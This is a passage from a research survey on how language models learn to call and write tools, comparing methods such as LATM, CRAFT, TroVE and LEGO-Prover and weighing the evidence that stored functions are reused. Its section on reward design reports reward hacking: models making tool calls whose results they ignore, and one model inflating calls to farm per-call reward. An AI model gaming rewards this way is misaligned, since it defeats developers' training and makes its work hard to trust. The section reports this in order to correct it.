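Reinforcement learning on the 32B model needed too much compute, so Li and colleagues tried it on a 1.5B model. With the opening-hint data, imitation raised the smaller model's average from 48.1% to 50.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 58.3%. A model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning to reason in words, without Python, averaged 56.3%, so Python gave a small advantage of 2 percentage points.

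### Demonstrations that disappear during training

A model that has never used a tool may succeed too rarely for reinforcement learning to work, but first training it to imitate example solutions requires a collection of them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a few examples in the prompt. In the first stage of training, each prompt contained three solved questions that showed how to call a search engine. The second stage used two examples and the last stage none, so the final model could search without examples in the prompt.

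The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on questions from Google users and tested them on five other sets of questions. The 3B model averaged 40.2% exact matches. The best rival that used reinforcement learning alone scored 31.1%, and one that began with imitation scored 37.3%. The 7B model averaged 49.1%, compared with 41.8% for its best rival, and the 14B model averaged 51.8%. Part of the lead may come from the search engine, because the paper calls it Google in one place and BM25, a keyword search, in another.

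The method is sensitive to its schedule. Adding a stage with one example between the last two stages cut the 7B model's score on one set from 75.4% to 20.8%. The model then tended to stop after one or two searches. Ye and colleagues attribute this to removing the examples too early.

The paper also compares the method with ReTool on mathematics, but this comparison is unreliable. It lists ReTool's scores of 67.0% and 49.3% under Qwen3-8B, but Feng and colleagues reported those scores for Qwen2.5-32B.

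### Trial calls

A model may misuse a new tool even when it has a description of the tool's interface, or call a familiar tool that doesn't fit the task. In one example from Gao and colleagues, a question requires the function `jokes_of_the_day()`, but the model calls `search()`, which is common in its training data, and gets the answer wrong.

Gao and colleagues trained models to test their tools before starting a task. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the training examples, in which it first made trial calls to see how the tools behaved and then solved the problem, correcting errors along the way. The researchers fine-tuned the models on examples from a set of 1,500 questions, then trained them with GRPO on 800 more.

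On StableToolBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 66.4% after this training and 61.5% after the same two stages with ordinary examples. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 66.3% and 71.1%. On the film-database benchmark, the Qwen2.5 model improved from 69% to 86%, whereas plain imitation had lowered its score. Qwen3-8B improved only from 79% to 82% on that benchmark.

The researchers also grouped tools by how similar their documentation was to that of the training tools. On problems that required tools from every group, the model with trial training used all groups about equally, while the model without it called tools from the most similar group more often.

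Trial calls take extra time, and calling a tool that deletes records or sends messages could do damage. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend sandboxes (isolated test environments) or other safeguards.

### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, separated the effects of a tool, imitation and reinforcement learning on a simple task. Their model, whose size they don't give, had to combine three or four numbers into a target, as in the Countdown puzzles described earlier, and could call a calculator. The table gives the percentage of 1,024 new problems that it solved:

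| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with calculator | 35.8 | 73.7 |
| RLOO, without calculator | 50.6 | 66.6 |
| RLOO, with calculator | 56.6 | 74.0 |
| GRPO, with calculator | 44.8 | 76.7 |
| DAPO, with calculator | 66.0 | 76.6 |

RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which all attempts are right or all are wrong, which here was 60.7% of groups. The runs also differed in settings such as the learning rate, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. GRPO became unstable, so its scores come from a copy of the model saved after 30 training steps, compared with 100 steps for the others.

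With the calculator, DAPO training nearly doubled the model's success rate for one attempt but added only three points for 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning thus mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. The calculator helped with both one and 16 attempts.

During RLOO training, the average number of calculator calls rose from less than one per attempt to about one, although only the final answer earned a reward. Reinforcement learning may just have strengthened a pattern from the imitation examples, where correct solutions ended with a call that confirmed the answer. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model learned when it needed a calculator.

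### How models game rewards for tool calls

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalise useless calls. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes "tool-call hacking", in which a model makes well-formed calls and answers correctly, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. To prevent this, it gives each piece of retrieved evidence an identifier and rewards the model for using that evidence. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) instead penalises each call that a judge model labels unnecessary. The judge, GPT-5 Nano, assesses whether a competent model could have answered without the tool, but that standard may not match the abilities of the model being trained.

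*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2025) points out that the final answer is also a coarse signal when a task involves several tools with many parameters. Developers therefore often reward the tool calls as well, but this can create new loopholes.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of chemistry tools, shows what can happen when extra calls cost nothing. Qwen2.5-7B earned reward for each call that matched a reference solution. It learned to make 18.33 calls per question, when the reference solutions averaged 3.15, and about half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of cases it reached the limit on calls without giving an answer. Its recall, the share of required calls that it made, was 98.3%, but its precision, the share of its calls that were required, was only 19.7%. The researchers fixed this by rewarding the F1 score, which is low if either value is low:

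F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model that made too many calls had an F1 of 0.33. With the new reward, F1 reached 0.95 and the number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the reference average. The imitation stage might have limited the problem, but the researchers had left it out.

*MATCH* (2026) gives credit for a call only if it names the right tool, and penalises a response with no call when one is required. It doesn't penalise extra calls, so it may leave a similar loophole. Its reinforcement learning stage also excludes questions that need no tool, so the model gets no practice at this stage in deciding whether to make a call.

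Penalising tool calls can make a model use tools too little. *S1-VL* (2026) trains a model to reason about scientific images. An early reward gave full marks for efficiency to responses with no calls, and the model stopped using tools altogether. The revised reward gives nothing for zero calls, full marks for one and less for each additional call, and adds a bonus for using any tool. This solved the problem but encourages the model to make a call even when a question doesn't need one.

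Rewards for working code carry a similar risk, because a model can earn them by running trivial programs. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a wrong answer can earn 0.6 if all its code runs, compared with 1.6 for a correct answer with working code. Li and colleagues instead penalized a response only when every piece of code in it failed. A penalty of 0.1 raised the 1.5B model's best score on AIME 2024 from 37.9% to 43.1%, but larger penalties such as 0.5 lowered performance, perhaps because they discouraged the model from experimenting.

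### Variety of tools in training

Training on more kinds of tools seems to help models use new ones, but the evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of tool variety from that of other differences in the training data. *DIVE* (2026) compares training data covering 373 tools with data covering only two. The larger set also has more varied sequences of calls, including some that retrieve information and then process it. *DIVE* links this variety to better results on unfamiliar tasks, which often require specialised tools and the same kind of sequence.

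*EnvFactory* (2026) varies the number of training environments, which are small software systems with their own tools and stored data. Models trained on 50, 75 and 85 environments did progressively better on unseen tasks with several rounds of tool calls. The second increase helped less than the first, which the researchers interpret as diminishing returns. But a smaller gain would be expected because the second increase added only ten environments, compared with 25 in the first. The larger sets probably also contained more training tasks.

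A model also has to adapt to the harness, the program that presents the tools and runs its calls. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a 30B Qwen3 model in one harness, ZeroClaw, and tested it in three:

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

After training only in ZeroClaw, the model gained 13.5 points there but 3.3 and 4.6 points in the two unfamiliar harnesses. Training in all three harnesses gave better results in each of them, including ZeroClaw, but left no unfamiliar harness to test. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training in several harnesses prepares a model for a new one.

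## Prompting a model to write functions for later problems

A language model can write tools as well as call them. The simplest methods keep the model frozen, meaning its weights never change. A program prompts the model for functions, then tests them, stores them, and adds them to the prompts for later problems.

### What makes a function reusable

A program written for one problem only has to produce one right answer. A function written as a tool must also take whatever varies between problems as parameters, and its interface must make clear to a caller who can't see the code what to pass in and what it returns. `smallest` meets both conditions, as long as its description includes the warning about shared factors.

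It isn't always obvious what should vary. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creation of Reusable and Diverse Toolsets for Enhancing LLM Reasoning*, give two word problems as an example. In the first, a merry-go-round horse at 24 feet makes 32 revolutions, and the question is how many a horse at 8 feet needs to cover the same distance. In the second, a person walks 300 metres in 10 minutes, and the question is how far they get in 25. A model might write this function for the first problem:

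```python
def cal_revolution(radius1, rev1, radius2):
    rate = radius1 / radius2
    rev2 = rate * rev1
    return rev2
```

The call `cal_revolution(24, 32, 8)` returns 96. Ma and colleagues consider this function too specific and propose one that calculates a ratio, with an option to square it for areas. But the code of `cal_revolution` already solves the walking problem, since `cal_revolution(25, 300, 10)` returns the correct 750 metres. Its interface makes it hard to reuse, because a caller looking for help with walking speed is unlikely to pick a function whose parameters are radii. The proposed replacement does little more than divide two numbers, which leaves the caller with most of the problem, deciding which number to divide by the other.

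One way to get a clear interface is to have the model write it before the code. In *ToolCoder* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the model starts with an empty function that has a name, typed parameters and a description, such as `get_directed_movie_count(director_name: str) -> int`. It then plans and fills in the code, and *ToolCoder* stores the smaller functions that ran successfully. On 100 questions about films, GPT-4o mini answered 78 correctly with the stored functions and 71 without them.

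### One model writes the function and a cheaper one calls it

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two models. In its method, LATM, GPT-4 gets three solved examples of a task and writes a general Python function. If the function crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again. It then writes calls to the function for three more examples and checks the results against the known answers. At this stage it can correct the calls but not the function. The code and the example calls then go into the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which writes one call for each new problem.

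One of the six tasks in the study was the remainder problem with larger numbers. GPT-4's function for it, `find_number`, runs the same search as the plain version of `smallest` but also takes an upper limit. If no number up to the limit fits, `find_number` stops and returns `None`, whereas `smallest` would keep searching forever. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each task, and how many of GPT-4's five attempts produced a usable function:

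| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo with the function | GPT-4 alone | Usable functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting objects in order | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 3 of 5 |
| Tracking swaps | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 4 of 5 |
| Closing brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 5 of 5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 5 of 5 |
| Remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 3 of 5 |

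These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. The function helped least on the task of ordering objects, probably because the caller has to translate every clue into a line of code before the function can search. A more capable caller isn't always better. GPT-4 scored 87.5% when it called the bracket function, because it sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the sequence to the function. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the functions, all five attempts failed on three of the tasks, mainly because its functions worked only on the examples in the prompt.

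To handle a mixed stream of problems, Cai and colleagues added a third model, the dispatcher, which matches each problem to a stored function or reports that none fits. It was right about 95% of the time, but it chose among only a handful of very different tasks.

### Libraries for more varied problems

One function per task isn't enough when the problems in a set differ. In *CRAFT*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried LATM on TabMWP, a set of questions about tables. LATM solved 9.3% of the questions, while ordinary programs solved 80.6%.

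*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead had ChatGPT write a new function for every problem. Given a first prompt, the model writes a general function, such as one that solves any system of three equations. Given a second, it writes code that calls the function with the problem's coefficients and, if the question requires it, adds up the three results. An interpreter runs both parts and returns any error message to the model, which then corrects the code.

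This method solved 59.7% of the competition problems in MATH, compared with 57.2% when one prompt covered both steps and 53.9% for ordinary programs with the same kind of repair. On TabMWP, separating the steps raised accuracy from 93.5% to 94.7% when the model also wrote a chain of thought, but lowered it from 91.6% to 90.5% when it didn't. The method doesn't keep its functions, so these results concern the value of thinking in general terms, not of reuse.

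CRAFT builds a library in advance from training problems. GPT-4 solves a varied sample of them, and the method keeps the programs that give correct answers. GPT-4 then makes each program general by replacing specific values with parameters, so "cat" becomes a parameter for any animal and the column name "date" becomes one for any column. To check the new function, GPT-4 solves the original problem again by calling it. If several functions have the same name and number of parameters, GPT-4 picks the most widely applicable one and the method discards the others.

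To search the library, the model writes a name and description for a function that would help solve the new problem. The system compares these with the stored names and descriptions, and compares the new problem with the ones that led to the stored functions. Each comparison produces a list of functions. Up to three functions that appear on more than one list go into the prompt, along with their code. If no function appears on more than one list, the model writes an ordinary program.

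On a set of questions about images, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45.4% with CRAFT and 35.0% without a library. Skipping the step that makes functions general lowered the score to 37.1%, and leaving function names out of the search lowered it to 36.4%. The libraries for all three kinds of task contained 988 functions, and Yuan and colleagues put the cost of building them at about $2,500.

### Growing a library while solving problems

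A library can also grow as the model works. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing functions such as `craftStoneShovel()`. It proposes a task that suits its current situation, writes a function for it, and revises the function for up to four rounds. The revisions use messages from the game, error messages, and feedback from a second copy of GPT-4, which judges whether the task succeeded. The function enters the library only if that copy judges that it did. For each new task, the system retrieves the five functions whose descriptions best match the plan.

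The researchers then moved the agent to a new world with four unfamiliar tasks. The agent needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task with the library and 26 to 36 without it. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with it and in none without it. The agents made only three attempts at each task. Minecraft also suits this approach unusually well because its recipes share many steps.

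*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) applies the idea to ordinary sets of questions and needs no known answers. For each question, the model writes five solutions that import a stored function, five that create a new one and five that do neither. The system runs all 15 and takes the most common answer. Among the solutions that gave this answer, it picks the one with the fewest operations and stores any new function it contains. When the researchers had the model choose which of the three kinds of solution to write, the results were much worse, so the model was evidently bad at predicting when it needed a new function.

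Every 200 questions, the system deletes functions used fewer than ½ log₁₀ n times, where n is the number of questions so far. Two uses are enough to keep a function until n passes 10,000, yet trimming made the libraries 74% to 90% smaller. With the open model Code Llama 7B, the final library for more than 5,000 TabMWP questions had ten functions.

Shared functions also made solutions easier for people to check. Six people judged whether solutions to 100 questions about tables were correct. They took 25.5 seconds per solution with ordinary programs, 30.7 with functions written for a single question and 17.5 with TroVE's functions. Their accuracy was 77% with ordinary programs and 87% to 88% with the other two.

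In the paper's comparison with earlier methods, TroVE solved 72% of the algebra problems in MATH with 16 functions, while CRAFT solved 68% with 282. However, TroVE used GPT-4, and the CRAFT score is the one Yuan and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison is therefore better evidence about library size than about accuracy.

Ma and colleagues argue that functions based on particular solutions will always be too narrow. Their method, KTCE, first has GPT-3.5 Turbo extract topics (such as algebra), concepts (quadratic equations) and key points (a way of solving them) from the training problems. It then writes functions for each key point and tries them on training problems for up to five rounds. KTCE tells the model how often each function was used and how often the answer was right, and the model can then delete, repair or combine functions. In one case, a formula for quadratic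 equations failed when the leading coefficient was zero, so the model added a check for that.

The final library for MATH had 1,317 functions, and solutions to 64.5% of the test problems used at least one, compared with 14.8% for TroVE. Accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 50.5% without the rounds of revision, so wide use of the library brought only a modest gain.

### When writing a function pays

Writing a function costs something once and saves something on each later problem. Let C be the cost of writing and testing the function, u the cost of each use, and s the cost of solving a problem afresh. After n problems, the total cost is C + nu with the function and ns without it, so the function pays when

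n > C / (s − u)

If u is as large as s, it never does.

In LATM, a GPT-4 call cost more than 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 Turbo call. Suppose the two calls cost 15 units and 1 unit, and that writing a function takes six GPT-4 calls, so that C = 90 and u = 1. If GPT-4 would otherwise solve every problem, s = 15 and the function saves money overall from the seventh problem onward. If GPT-3.5 Turbo would otherwise solve them, s is about 1 and the function saves no money, although it may be worth having for its accuracy.

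If the function can be wrong, failed attempts at writing it raise C. If three in five attempts succeed, as with the scheduling task, and each attempt takes 90 units, a usable function takes 150 units on average.

A function that passes its tests may still fail on a share e of later problems. If it crashes, the solver has to start afresh, which raises the average cost of a use to u + es. A silent failure can be worse, as when the modular version of `smallest` returned 81 instead of 21. If each wrong answer does damage w, the average cost is u + ew, and the function pays after C / (s − u − ew) problems. (Solving afresh produces errors too, so e should count only the additional ones.)

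If a dispatcher reads every incoming problem at a cost d to find a function for it, and a function fits only a share f of the problems, the average saving per incoming problem is f(s − u) − d.

| Case | Saving per problem | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Function always works | 14 | 7 |
| Three in five attempts at writing it succeed | 14 | 11 |
| It crashes on 20% of problems | 11 | 9 |
| It is silently wrong on 10%, with damage of 100 each | 4 | 23 |
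| It fits one problem in ten, and each lookup costs 1 | 0.4 | 225 |

If each silent error does 100 units of damage, a silent error rate of 14% cancels the saving. Better testing can therefore be worthwhile. If another 60 units of testing cut the silent error rate from 10% to 2%, the function produces a net saving after 13 problems instead of 23.

Measured cases fall in a similar range. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), models wrote programs to check whether a web agent had completed its task, so that a model didn't have to judge this each time. The median program paid for itself after 12 uses with the cheaper of two models and after 10 with the more expensive one, but individual programs took from 2 to 36 uses. *ReproBridge* (2026) spent $5,026 preparing 36 machine-learning papers so that agents could rerun their experiments. In its worked example, this made each pass through all 36 papers $409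 cheaper, so the preparation pays for itself after 13 passes.

Comparisons between methods depend on whether they count C. In their survey of tools, Wang and colleagues found that CRAFT needed less compute than CREATOR on both tasks they compared, but only when they left out the compute used to build CRAFT's library.

### Building functions on request

More recent systems write a function when a problem requires one that the library lacks. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called UCT. The main model searches the library while working through a problem. If it finds nothing suitable, it writes a "build ticket" that summarises the context and states what the function should do.

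A separate process then writes the function and its tests, runs them in a sandbox and has a second model criticise the code. This repeats until the function passes both the tests and the review. The main model then continues with the new function, without the debugging record in its context. Between batches of work, the system merges similar functions and deletes those that are rarely used or often fail.

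Shen and colleagues tested UCT on 959 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, some of them about images. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 60.2% when it reasoned in words, 69.1% with CRAFT and 83.2% with UCT. UCT scored 77.3% without the merging and deleting. The paper also lists a score without the critic, but the overall, mathematics and science figures are identical to CRAFT's, so it may not be a separate measurement.

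Of the library's 207 functions, 93.1% were used at least once on the test questions and 77.1% at least ten times. But the researchers had chosen questions that call for computation, which favours a library of calculating functions. UCT also started with web search and image tools that the model that reasoned in words didn't have, so the gain can't be credited to the library alone.

Systems differ in how they organize their stored functions. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026) groups similar functions after each batch and merges them, for example turning several web scrapers into one. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) splits each new function into small parts before storing it, and deletes little-used parts when the library is full. Small parts fit more problems but save less work on each. For example, `fits` from the remainder problem would be useful in many programs, but it replaces only one comparison.

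Current models also write helper programs as they work. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one script in 84.8% of the computer tasks tested. It ran about a quarter of the saved files more than once, but that count appears to include repeated runs within the same task.

### Why the writer doesn't improve

When the model is frozen, the results of using a function can change the library or the prompt, but not the weights of the model that writes the next function. For example, UCT can delete a function that has no callers, and KTCE can report usage counts to the model. Methods with a frozen model encourage reusable code mainly by asking for it in the prompt. LATM's prompt asks for a "generic Python function", and Voyager's says "make it generic and reusable".

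Tests only partly make up for this, because they mostly check a function on the problem it came from or on very similar ones. CRAFT's check would accept even the faulty modular version of `smallest`, because that version solves the original remainder problem. TroVE's vote can select a mistake that most of the solutions share. In UCT, the same model writes the function and its tests, so a misreading of the build ticket can affect both.

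These checks also don't show whether a function's interface is clear. LATM and CRAFT put the function's code into the caller's prompt, so the caller can read the code if the description is poor. In a large library, the caller first has to find the function by its name and description, and may never find a correct function with a misleading name.

When a model gets a later problem wrong, it is hard to tell from the final answer what to fix. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) points out that the model writing the function may have misunderstood the task, specified the interface badly or left a bug in the code, or the model calling it may have used a good function wrongly. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore trains a single model to write and use functions, with separate rewards for whether its functions work on new questions, how good the code is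 and whether the interface description matches the code.

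## Whether stored functions are reused and whether they help

A model with a library often scores higher than the same model without one. The higher score doesn't show that the model used the library, that it called stored functions on problems other than the ones they came from, or that those calls produced the extra correct answers. TroVE, for example, makes 15 attempts at each question and chooses an answer by vote, which could raise accuracy even if the library stayed empty.

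Use, reuse and benefit each need separate evidence. A model has used a stored function if its solution calls it. To show reuse, researchers have to check that the function was called on a different problem from the one it came from. To test whether reuse improves results, they have to stop problems from sharing functions while keeping everything else the same, including the number of attempts.

### When a function is worth storing

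Research on program synthesis had a criterion for a good library before language models could write code well. DreamCoder, a system that Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, learned to solve drawing and text-editing tasks by collecting useful pieces of its earlier solutions. In essence, it looked for the library that gave the smallest description length:

description length = length of the library + length of all solutions written with it

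Stitch (Bowers et al., 2023) applies the same idea to a given set of programs and searches directly for the functions that shorten the programs most. By this criterion, a function is worth keeping if it shortens the programs by more than the length of its own definition.

In the remainder problem, storing the function `smallest` shortens the total code only if the function is used more than once. Counting each name, number, keyword and operator as one symbol and ignoring punctuation, the program that searches for the answer to a single problem has 27 symbols. The plain version of `smallest` has 26, and a call such as `print(smallest([2, 3, 2], [3, 5, 7]))` has 8. One problem therefore takes 34 symbols with the stored function, instead of 27 without it. Two problems take 42 instead of 54, and ten take 106 instead of 270.

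The helper `fits` does much worse. It replaces `x % 3 == 2`, which has five symbols, with `fits(x, 2, 3)`, which has four. Storing it takes 11 symbols, so it shortens the total only if it is used at least 12 times. Storing a function that Python already provides, such as the greatest common divisor, takes up space and saves no symbols.

Description length is a limited guide for language models because it measures how well a library compresses existing solutions, not whether a function gives correct results on new inputs or whether a model will find that function when needed.

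### Reuse in LEGO-Prover and TroVE

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) counted how often two systems, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, reused what they had stored. In LEGO-Prover, a model writes proofs that a program called Isabelle can check. Its library holds lemmas, small proved statements that a longer proof can use much as a program uses a function. One part of the system, the prover, attempts problems with lemmas from the library in its prompt. Another part, the evolver, revises stored lemmas and tries to prove new ones that the prover has requested.

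LEGO-Prover wrote more than 20,000 lemmas while working on miniF2F, a set of formally stated competition problems. The researchers searched the published logs, which cover the final attempts that produced 495 successful proofs. The prompts for those attempts included only 1,233 lemmas. One lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in more. When they searched only for lemma names, to allow for small edits, they found six that appeared in two proofs.

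The evolver might still have reused lemmas in ways that can't be seen in these logs. To check, the researchers gave every problem its own separate library and ran the system with GPT-4o mini on 12 problems, with 50 attempts at each. Over two trials, this version solved only one problem fewer than the original. The test is small, and 12 problems offer few chances to share lemmas, but the result fits the researchers' explanation that LEGO-Prover gains from self-correction. When Isabelle rejects a lemma in a failed attempt, the evolver tries to prove it again, which gives the system extra chances to solve a problem without using work from other problems.

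For TroVE, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran the system with Code Llama 7B on 3,201 test questions from MATH. The final libraries held 15 functions, not counting import statements such as `import math`. Only two of the functions appeared again in correct solutions. `is_perfect_square` did so once and `is_prime` twice, which makes three successful reuses in total. (Ma and colleagues' figure of 14.8% for TroVE counts problems whose solutions used a library function, so it may include functions used on the problem they were written for.)

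The researchers then replaced the five attempts per question that imported stored functions with more attempts of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, and the increase was statistically significant in two. In number theory, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. Only geometry did slightly better with the library, and its library contained only import statements. TroVE's gains therefore seem to come from sampling many solutions and voting rather than from reusing stored functions.

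These results don't show that the systems are incapable of reuse. After reading through MATH, the researchers suspected that its questions are too varied and that standard Python libraries already cover what they have in common. The function `is_prime` supports the second point, since the mathematics library SymPy already has a test for prime numbers. New functions may therefore have been able to reduce the description length only slightly.

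### LEGO-Prover at equal cost

A stored lemma could also help as an example that the model adapts instead of copying. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this possibility with newer models, again on miniF2F. They measured how closely a lemma resembles a proof by

d = (fewest words of the lemma to delete or replace) / (number of words in the lemma)

where the remaining words must appear in the proof in the same order, with any amount of text between them. If a lemma has ten words and eight of them appear in order in the proof, d is 0.2. A copied lemma has a d of 0.

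The prover used some of its lemmas, but hardly any helped with more than one problem. With GPT-4o mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a lemma from the prompt word for word, and 47 contained a lemma's name. Lemmas from the prompt also resembled the proofs more closely than lemmas the system had written but not retrieved. However, the researchers found no word-for-word reuse across problems with any model, and only one case of reuse by name, in a faulty step that the system's automatic repairs then replaced. When they counted only lemmas that resembled proofs of at least two problems, the retrieved ones did no better than the others. The lemmas were evidently too specific to the problems they came from.

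The study also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that prompts a model to turn a proof in words directly into a formal one. The original comparison had given both methods the same number of attempts. But a LEGO-Prover attempt takes several model calls and the evolver runs alongside it, so each attempt costs about 6 times as much with the GPT-4o models and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

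| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

LEGO-Prover appears to help the stronger models when the number of attempts is equal, but at equal cost its lead disappears or becomes too small to matter. Those models were tested on only roughly 24 or 49 problems, so a modest benefit is still possible. The result for GPT-4o mini, which was tested on the full test set, is clearly negative.

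A library might need time to grow before it helps, so the researchers also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove enough extra attempts to match LEGO-Prover's full cost. With both GPT-4o models, Draft-Sketch-Prove did as well as LEGO-Prover or better throughout. The researchers could not afford to run this comparison with o3-mini.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues knew of no other study of model-written libraries that had controlled for compute. They also pointed to DynaSaur, an agent that set a record on the GAIA benchmark even though its developers reported little reuse of its stored functions. More computation per attempt would explain how DynaSaur set the record with so little reuse.

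### High reuse rates on science problems

*Beyond Static Tools*, from January 2026, reports far more reuse. Its method, Test-Time Tool Evolution, divides a science problem into steps and looks for a stored function for each one. If it finds none, it writes one, splits it into small parts and stores those that differ enough from what the library already has. The researchers measured the share of stored functions with at least k uses:

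TRR@k = (stored functions with at least k uses) / (all stored functions)

TRR stands for "tool reuse rate", but a single use is enough for TRR@1, and that use may be on the problem the function was written for. TRR@2 is closer to reuse as defined here. *Beyond Static Tools* gives these rates, in percent, for three sets of problems:

| Problem set | 1 use or more | 2 or more | 5 or more | 10 or more |
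|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEvo | 99 | 94 | 66 | 41 |
| SciBench | 89 | 71 | 40 | 21 |
| SciEval | 48 | 35 | 15 | 5 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the counts for LEGO-Prover and TroVE. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted only correct solutions that contained the stored lemma or function. The new method's pseudocode counts a use whenever a step retrieves a function, whether or not the answer turns out to be right. It also counts a use of a stored function when the system writes a new one that closely resembles it, even though the solution runs the new one. If the published rates come from this counter, they include events that are not reuse.

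The size limit also raises the rates. The library holds at most 500 functions, and when it is full, the system deletes the least-used ones. SciEvo has 1,590 problems, so if each had four steps, there would be 6,360 steps for at most 500 functions, or about 13 steps per function.

Even so, the measures probably don't explain the whole difference, because the problems are also much more alike. Many textbook questions in physics and chemistry need the same unit conversions and the same few laws, while competition problems seldom share such steps. In one of the paper's examples, the system has to find the molar mass of a gas from its density, temperature and pressure. It retrieves stored functions for three of the four steps and writes a new one for the gas's molar volume, which many other gas problems also need.

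SciEvo also favours Test-Time Tool Evolution because the researchers used that method to build the benchmark's library of 925 functions from seed questions, many of them from SciBench and SciEval. On SciEval itself, 35% of functions were used at least twice, which may be a better guide to reuse on problems that weren't designed around the method.

The gas example also shows why a high reuse rate can be weak evidence that stored functions help. One of the three retrieved functions converts the density from kilograms per cubic metre to grams per litre. These units are equal, so the function returns the 1.23 it was given, and the call counts as a use even though it saves no work.

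The evidence on accuracy is less clear than the evidence on reuse. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method solved 62% of SciEvo, compared with 36% for ordinary programs and 33% for chain of thought. In a breakdown by subject, however, *Beyond Static Tools* lists the same model without tools at 50% to 55% on the same benchmark. Against that baseline, a library of 500 functions adds 4 to 12 points. Adding functions also sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-4o solved 63.8% of the chemistry problems with 100 functions and 57.8% with 500, perhaps because similar functions are harder to tell apart. The paper's ablation varies how the system searches the library but doesn't test what happens if problems can't share functions. The study is therefore good evidence that reuse can be common when problems share steps, but it doesn't show that reuse caused the gain.

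### Whether the functions work on new inputs

Reusing stored functions helps a model only if the functions are correct. *Tool-Genesis* tests models on writing whole sets of tools from a description of what users need, with no interface given. It covers 86 sets, with 508 tools in total. Unit tests then check each tool a model has written, and a different model, Qwen3-14B, tries to complete tasks with the set. The benchmark scales Qwen3-14B's success rate against the rate it achieves with the original tools.

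Models that can run and repair their own code are much better at fixing code that won't run than code that runs but returns the wrong result. In a single pass, 75.9% of the tool servers GPT-5.1 wrote started correctly, but only 16.1% of its tools passed the strict unit tests, which include edge cases and invalid inputs, and its success rate was 37.2%. When GPT-5.1 could run and repair its code over up to ten steps, 94.1% of the servers started, 24.6% of the tools passed the strict tests, and the success rate rose to 60.4%. For Gemini 3 Flash, repair raised the share of servers that started from 14.0% to 97.7% and the share of tools that passed from 3.7% to 25.5%.

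The success rates are far higher than the pass rates on strict tests, presumably because ordinary tasks rarely involve edge cases. A faulty function can therefore seem to work for a long time before an unusual input makes it fail. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) examined this problem in *Beyond Task Completion* with a benchmark called EvolveTool-Bench. An agent works through 11 related tasks and keeps its library of functions from one task to the next. Some tasks need a new function, others could reuse an earlier one, and one requires an earlier skill again after the library has changed. The pilot used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with three ways of writing functions.

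The researchers collected 222 functions and tested each one on new inputs for its intended skill. Of these, 215 (96.8%) got every answer wrong. Most failures were silent, since on average the functions ran without crashing on about half of the difficult inputs. Functions written by people passed all the tests, so the tests were passable. In the same sessions, the agent completed about a third of the tasks that had a reliable check, but that score did not show whether its library of functions worked.

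The 96.8% figure may still overstate the problem, because the tests cover a whole skill, such as decoding a file format, while some of the functions do only part of it. In a second pilot with Claude Sonnet, the functions that scored zero included one that computes a standard checksum and one that computes an authentication code. Either could do what its description says and still fail tests that require a fully decoded file. It would be fairer to test such helpers separately from functions described as performing the whole skill.

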